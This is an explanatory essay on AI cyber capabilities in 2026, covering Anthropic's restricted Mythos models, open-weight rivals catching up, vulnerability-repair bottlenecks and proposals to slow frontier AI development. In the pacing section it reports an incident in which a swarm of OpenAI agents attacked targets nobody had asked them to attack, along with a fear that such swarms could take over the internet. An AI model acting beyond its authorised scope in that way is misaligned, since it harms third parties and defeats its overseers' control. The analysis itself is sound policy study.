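### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. It instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model, which Anthropic did not expect to take long. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

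Customers of a closed model like Claude Mythos send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the model's parameters. The developer can monitor requests and refuse some. Anthropic therefore had to protect one file of parameters and vet about 50 users, which was enough only until somebody else built a similar model.

Within weeks, OpenAI had a model that appeared close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10, and no earlier model had completed it at all, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 closed too, and Just Security describes its parallel programme for vetted defenders. The gap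 between the two models may have been wider than early comparisons suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some of those comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic's partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. Wexler writes in *Anthropic is sending Mythos 5, the model it called too dangerous* that it went to US government partners and about 150 vetted organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic also released Fable 5, the same underlying model with its cyber safeguards switched on.

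Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company switched both models off for all users that night. The department later let specific trusted partners use the models again. It lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

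The order had no effect on Chinese developers. During the order's second weekend, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew wide praise. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) put it level with Opus 4.8, a model Anthropic sold to the public, at working independently on long tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the best open-weight model for cyber work but well behind the strongest closed American models.

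Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the government had denied defenders the best model just as attackers gained a good one they could run privately. His complaint fairly describes those 18 days but fits the rest of the period less well, because Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since April.

Z.ai launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company withheld the parameters for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then published them in late August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company presented the release as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, but acknowledged that it could not control how people used the parameters after release.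 On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) stated that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised to release its parameters by 4 November. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot said it had first deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits. The parameters came out in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level.

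| Restricted model | Later model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.5, closed; test results on 30 April | 23 days |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | GLM-5.3, parameters published around 28 August | 143 days, or 4.7 months |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Kimi K3.1 Pro, parameters due by 4 November | 211 days, or 6.9 months |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Kimi K3.1 Pro, parameters due by 4 November | 148 days, or 4.9 months |

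Anthropic's restriction does not account for all of this time. If the company had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, nobody could have downloaded it, and Z.ai and Moonshot would still have needed months to build their own models, though perhaps fewer, since public access would have let them distill it. The restriction did keep Mythos from people who would have got past the safeguards on a public version. Anthropic admitted in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. But once OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, restricting Mythos alone could protect people only to the extent that Mythos was the better model.

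Defenders therefore had an adaptation buffer of about five to seven months. Most of that time came from how far behind open-weight developers were, which Anthropic did not control.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July, AISI tried to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its researchers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that call for ten years' experience. They then matched open-weight models to closed models with similar success rates and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind.

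The researchers also used the simulated company network from the GPT-5.5 test, which they think would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model from almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

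The summary slightly favors the open-weight models. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber ability, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, though a determined attacker might. The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either of the Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

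Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on this index, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the index to compare GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, with the closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a smaller gap, of four months, across all subjects.

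Barry's result does not fit well with Anthropic's statement that comparable models had arrived. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's August release, in January or February, Mythos Preview was not yet public, so by this measure GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic based its comparison on the ability to build a complete exploit without help, which is only part of what the index covers, and Anthropic also competes with Z.ai. An open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview therefore probably arrived between late August and early November.

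The American and British governments had found a much larger gap in July, when they tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave K3 a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, and GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). On the simulated network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole network once in ten attempts, while the best American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public could not buy models that performed like this.

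The size of a gap in scores is a poor guide to how long the gap will last. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro 100 days after it released K3. According to Maier, the two models have the same base and differ mainly in the further training Moonshot gave the new one. An estimate in July, based on K3's score, that Chinese developers were years behind would have been badly wrong by the autumn.

For the December comparison, AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin (2026) reports the results in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On the first network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither completed the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had completed the week before.

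These numbers are not enough to tell which model is better, because two models that each succeed a quarter of the time would still get different scores in about four out of five such comparisons. The simulated networks also had no defenders, and AISI warned that success on them does not mean a model could break into a well-defended network. But each successful run with Kimi cost only about $42, so an attacker could afford many failures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027.

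### The count in May

Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, gives the fullest figures on what defenders did with the time. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the two most serious levels. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

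Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which much of the internet depends on and which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 flaws. Anthropic published more detail on those that the model itself rated as high or critical:

| Stage reached by 22 May | High or critical flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported the flaw | 6,202 |
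| A security firm or Anthropic checked it | 1,752 |
| The check showed that it was real | 1,587 |
| The check confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

(The 530 include up to 175 that Anthropic sent without checking, because some maintainers asked for them directly.)

If the unchecked reports were as reliable as the checked ones, the 6,202 reports included nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had fixed about 2 per cent of that number. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon because most maintainers were still within the industry's usual 90-day window. It also thought it had missed some unannounced fixes.

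Even so, the work looked likely to take longer than the buffer. If Anthropic sent all 530 reports in the 45 days after it announced the project, it would need about 11 months at that pace just to tell maintainers about all 3,900 flaws, and the maintainers would still have to write the fixes. D was between five and seven months, while A was probably more than eleven for open-source software, unless the pace improved a great deal. A may have been much shorter for large companies repairing their own products.

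When Anthropic said in September that comparable models had arrived, it still cited the May count of more than 10,000 flaws. The number of flaws repaired would be a better measure of whether the delay had been long enough. On 6 October Anthropic moved the project's members into a larger programme, which has three levels of access and is open to applications from other security professionals.

The counts of discoveries also call for some caution. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing at the time, and people who search much harder will find more flaws with almost any tool. The security company AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised.

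curl, a program that transfers data for countless other programs, is a useful test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. There Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. One heavily inspected program is a hard test for any scanner, but the result does suggest that defenders could have found many of the same flaws without Mythos. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this work was that it usually raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

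### Why repairs were slower than discoveries

A model can search a thousand projects for flaws at once, but people have to deal with the results one at a time. Someone first reproduces the flaw and judges its severity. If it is real, they check whether a fix already exists and report the flaw to the maintainers, who have to design a repair that does not break anything else. Every user then has to install the repair.

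Many maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, so a volunteer who can handle only one at a time would need 24 weeks for a dozen, about as long as the buffer. A model that found the same dozen in an hour rather than a day would hardly change that. In the earlier example of the door locks, hiring more locksmiths would have helped much more than giving the existing ones a complete list of vulnerable doors.

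Businesses that own their code can fix it much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning and repairing code, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not say how serious these were, so the total is not directly comparable with the 75. The company attributes the difference in speed largely to customers fixing their own code without having to go through volunteers.

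Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because it shows anyone who reads it where the flaw was, and machines remain vulnerable until users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes this "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. Better models shorten the time an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. Faster updates therefore became more urgent during 2026, even for flaws that defenders had already found.

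In hindsight, this bottleneck was probably a reason for Anthropic to give more of its money to maintainers. It offered up to $100 million in credits for free use of the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups. Partners could use the credits to draft and test fixes as well as to look for flaws, but credits could not pay a volunteer to take a month off work. Anthropic later agreed to help an open-source foundation sort through bug reports.

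### Nonproliferation, the buffer and resilience

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists relies partly on protecting model parameters from theft. In this case another developer built and published a similar model, which protecting Anthropic's parameters could not have prevented. Supporters of nonproliferation can fairly reply that nobody tried the whole policy. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rival governments share an interest in keeping such tools, like nuclear weapons, from terrorists. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might have stopped Chinese companies from publishing their models' parameters.

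Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's attempt to weaken its own model suggest that Chinese developers take the danger somewhat seriously. But Moonshot's K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on the new networks. An agreement would also have had to cover every developer able to build such a model, and their number grows each year as costs fall.

Project Glasswing is closer to the limited delay that Toner supports, since Anthropic openly predicted that others would catch up and gave defenders the model first. The seven-month delay was shorter than the year or two that, by her account, many supporters of nonproliferation would accept. Companies with their own security teams could also make far more use of it than a small open-source project or a hospital. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that the main danger is that defenders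 will not keep up with attackers, who have stronger incentives and fewer obstacles to automating their work.

Kapoor and Narayanan prioritise resilience. They argue that restricting models concentrates power in a few companies, and that the best defences usually sit close to the point of attack, such as filters that catch fraudulent email. They also expected automated flaw-finding tools to help defenders more than attackers, because a software company can search its own code before release. The figures from May support part of this. Companies that controlled their own code repaired it quickly, some of them using a model that anyone could buy. However, a search tool alone does not make old software safer if it has too few maintainers.

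Restriction can also hinder resilience. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading American models prevented them from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that an open system which stops one attack can protect against millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, who considers the claim overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change their methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

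Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals. The breach at Hugging Face shows that some defenders need a model they can run without asking permission, but it doesn't show that they need it on the same day as everyone else. Anthropic tried to meet that need by giving vetted organisations access, and the main weakness of this approach was that few organisations had access at first. However, the partners made products used by billions of people, so their repairs also protected many who never used Mythos.

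All three positions leave room for a short head start, so they conflict less over the first six months of a new capability than over what follows. They disagree about whether to keep trying to restrict a capability once a downloadable model has it. By November 2026, doing so would have required recalling copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro from private computers around the world, which nobody can do.

### Whether an open release in April would have been tolerable

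Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, doubts that the head start mattered much. In the autumn he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden break. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of new harm. He was answering people such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

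Critical vulnerabilities then emerged in popular software, including the code-hosting system GitLab, in what some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He wrote that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. In his view, most of the trouble so far had affected companies that run large digital services, and public infrastructure was still working.

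His original evidence has a more basic problem. GLM-5.3 appeared almost five months after Mythos Preview, after the largest software companies had spent months repairing their products. One would expect a quiet September both if Mythos had never been very dangerous and if the head start had worked. The effect of an open release in April remains unknown because nobody has published an estimate of how many of the flaws that partners fixed by August would have been found and used by attackers first.

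October's wave of disclosures is just as hard to interpret. A disclosure usually means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, so a sharp rise can come from defenders finding more flaws. Lambert thought this was happening when he described people rushing to patch the internet and emergency teams under strain. The flaws had probably been in the software for some time, and it is unclear whether attackers with open-weight models found them first. Successful break-ins would be a better measure, but victims often discover them months later and many never report them.

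## Proposals to slow frontier AI, from 2023 to 2026

Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, nobody can take it back. Some researchers and company heads therefore want to act earlier, by slowing the few companies that reach new abilities first. They call this pacing: limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, without stopping it. The first proposal to slow AI, in 2023, was for a complete pause, and AI companies ignored it. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were publicly saying that the industry should slow down.

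### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. If developers refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. The legal researcher Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company could be confident the others would follow. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July.

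The letter set its limit at a fixed level of ability, which would have become harder to enforce in a longer pause. If training costs fall 3.9-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a model that cost $100 million to train in March 2023 would have cost about $1.7 million three years later. Inspectors would then have had to monitor hundreds of companies instead of a handful.

In *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a pause that would begin only when a test found dangerous abilities. Developers would test their most advanced models for abilities such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, keep it and similar models off the market, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same with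 their own similar models. All of them would resume once safety measures reached an agreed standard.

The scheme has four versions, ranging from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one required by law. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models are similar, both of which are hard to define. They want pauses to be rare because pausing is so intrusive, but they also don't want to miss a dangerous model.

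The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for much more in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Nobody had such a system, so at first the ban would have restricted only the leading companies. But it had no end date, and if it lasted for decades, cheaper training would bring superintelligence within reach of smaller developers. Enforcing the ban would then become as hard as containing any other fixed ability.

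Employees of the AI companies asked for less in July 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, reports that 1,224 of them signed a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes put the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, with SpaceX conspicuously missing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote on the letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that he wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

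On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier AI development now. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. Earlier that year, he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

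His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with roughly an employee's access, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

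Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed and promised outside evaluators the same access. Musk, who rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". According to one of the employees who signed the July letter, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already supported being able to slow down.

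On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

| Proposal | Who would slow | What they would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI developers | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Not specified, though the pause had to be verifiable |
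| Coordinated pausing, September 2023 | Developers of frontier models | Work on any model similar to one that fails a danger test | Whistleblowers, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Everyone | Developing superintelligence | Not specified |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | An international effort would develop the tools |
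| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Frontier companies in democracies, then other countries | The rate of unchecked progress | Evaluators inside each company |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Frontier companies, by law | Use of a new model in AI research for its first 60 to 90 days | Government agencies or licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company |

### Why the frontier is easier to slow

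Pacing targets the most advanced models, so falling costs undermine it much less than they undermine control of a fixed capability. Each new leading model still requires huge numbers of chips, which come from a few suppliers and which few companies can afford.

The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this dependence "a significant source of leverage" for anyone trying to hold AI back. But its author is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country, and more so about an international agreement. The biologists who paused some experiments in 1974 were also few, but they had no products to sell or investors to repay.

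AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction. The policy has to work only until someone first reaches that level, probably one of the leading companies. After that, pacing can delay the next level, but it cannot stop the spread of capabilities that have already been developed.

### How inspectors could check

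A slowdown has to be verifiable because each participant gains by cheating while the others wait. Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. According to Felstead, Anthropic wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with advance agreement on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

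Inspectors can detect a large cluster from sales records, electricity use and satellite photographs, but from outside, a cluster that serves customers looks much like one that trains a new model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell them apart. Chip makers would first have to build chips that occasionally save a copy of the model they are working on, and the developer would keep records of the model's training. An inspector could then rerun part of the training and check whether it produces the saved copy.

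Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 10,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But sampling works only for declared chips, and smuggled ones would not be on any American exporter's list of deliveries to China. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills Amodei supports, would require exported chips to reveal their location. That would help more with future sales than with chips that have already gone missing.

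Research is much harder to detect than training. A better algorithm may come from a few people running small experiments, and it makes every existing chip more useful. Evaluators inside a company could notice such work, and so could employees willing to report it. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes for this reason, and also propose letting a third party read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

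Amodei compares his embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise, but the company decides what to do about it. Evaluators in San Francisco also can't tell what a laboratory in Beijing is doing, and no agency has the authority to inspect both.

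### What a freeze on computing power would gain

The computing power used to train the largest models has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as useful. Together they multiply effective computing power by 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 a year, or nearly 450,000 in five years. Suppose that governments forbid any training run larger than today's largest and that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Reaching the same point then takes

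t = 5 × ln(13.5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 11.8 years.

The freeze therefore makes five years of progress take about twelve. The added time is proportional to how far away the danger is, so if a dangerous level were only one year away when the freeze began, the freeze would add about 1.4 years.

AI could reduce this gain by doing some of the research itself. If it doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve threefold every six months, or ninefold a year. The same total progress would then take less time with or without a freeze:

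| Speed of algorithmic research | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years without a freeze | Years with a freeze | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Twice as fast | 9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Three times | 27 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Five times | 243 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

These figures probably understate what a strict freeze would achieve. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly if runs stopped growing. But a limit on the size of training runs would not prevent a company from moving chips from serving customers to research.

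Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed something close to a freeze in the United States. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece opposing their bill, says it would outlaw building more AI computing power in the country, as well as related exports. Companies could keep using the chips they already have.

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Such a limit addresses the weakness in the table, because AI systems that do research also need chips. It would be harder to verify than a ban on new data centres, since inspectors would have to find out what each company was using its chips for.

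### Rivals, catch-up and incumbents

The Free Beacon's main objection is that rivals would continue developing AI. It cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and argues that American promises of protection did more than the treaty to restrain the rest. Four newcomers in more than fifty years would be an excellent result for a slowdown that needs to last only a few years. But the comparison favours the critics in another way, because new nuclear powers did not end deterrence, whereas a single developer that ignored a pause might build the system the others were trying to delay.

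The smaller a country's lead, the more it risks by slowing alone. Chinese open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so a slowdown that set American developers back more than half a year could give up the lead if Chinese developers kept their present speed. Chinese developers might slow too, because those who distil American models would have weaker models to copy. Companies do sometimes hold back alone. According to Berkowitz, OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

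Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. The forecaster Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince the Chinese government that the offer was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Lifland's conclusion follows if he is right about how long the safety work will take, but nobody knows how long that will be.

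Neither plan has a willing partner yet. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Anthropic gave China some grounds for suspicion. On the day of Amodei's first essay, the company's head of public policy called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Chip controls may give American negotiators something to offer, but a government already short of chips will wonder whether a pause is meant to keep it behind.

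Others worry that progress would jump when the pause ended. If companies stopped training but kept buying chips and improving algorithms, they could resume with 3.7 times as much effective computing power as before after a six-month pause, or 13.5 times as much after a year. They would be no further ahead than without the pause, but they would get there in one step, without having studied the models in between. Lifting the limit gradually would avoid most of this. Alaga and Schuett would stop companies from publishing related research during a pause, but are less certain whether the research itself should stop. A waiting period causes a smaller jump because companies keep training and testing models.

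The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open source and concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) similarly objects that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to regulate and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Whether a slowdown helps the leaders depends on its terms. A cap on the largest training runs restricts the leaders first and lets smaller companies catch up. Compulsory audits and licences cost a small company a larger share of its budget, and a ban on publishing model parameters would remove some of the leaders' cheapest competitors. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason not to let the companies write the terms, though it doesn't make his warning wrong.

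### Antitrust law

American companies may also break antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead thinks courts could treat a formal agreement to pause the same way. A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement.

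Even a court that heard the justification might reject it. When a professional association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, the Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the industry. But companies would face years of litigation and the risk of triple damages before they found out. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

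One of Alaga and Schuett's versions reduces the antitrust risk by having each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict its competitors' products. He also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance on safety agreements. A law requiring companies to stop at specified danger levels would largely remove the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

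In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss slowing down together could also discuss prices or customers. Felstead does not want a general exemption either. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a private agreement, but it is no reason for Congress to avoid imposing a slowdown.

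### Since September

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these measures by itself slows AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

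The audits could later help verify a slowdown, but only if they cover how fast a company is advancing as well as how carefully it works. Because the accord is voluntary, its auditors, like Anthropic's embedded evaluators, have no government penalty to back up their findings.

Any slowdown would begin at a time of rapid AI progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, as Felstead reported in June. Amodei wrote in September that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer.

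Neither statement includes a growth rate for effective computing power. As a rough illustration, suppose that total progress in the frozen-computing example becomes twice as fast while computing power still grows 4.5-fold a year. Algorithms would then have to improve about 3.4 times as fast as before. The original five years of progress would take two and a half years, or three and a half if computing power were frozen. The freeze would therefore delay that progress by one year, compared with nearly seven in the original example.

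Anthropic has begun to slow itself slightly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed the first, general stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*.

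Lifland's group used its own forecasting model to estimate how long such measures would delay two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

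The group estimated that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effects are small because researchers keep working during a wait and lose only the extra help the new model would have given them over the old one. These are median results with wide uncertainty and assume a company applies the wait to every improvement.

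The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more favourable and thinks the wait is useful practice for a company before it needs a longer one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the two measures to cost the company much.

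## What extra time could be used for, and what it would cost

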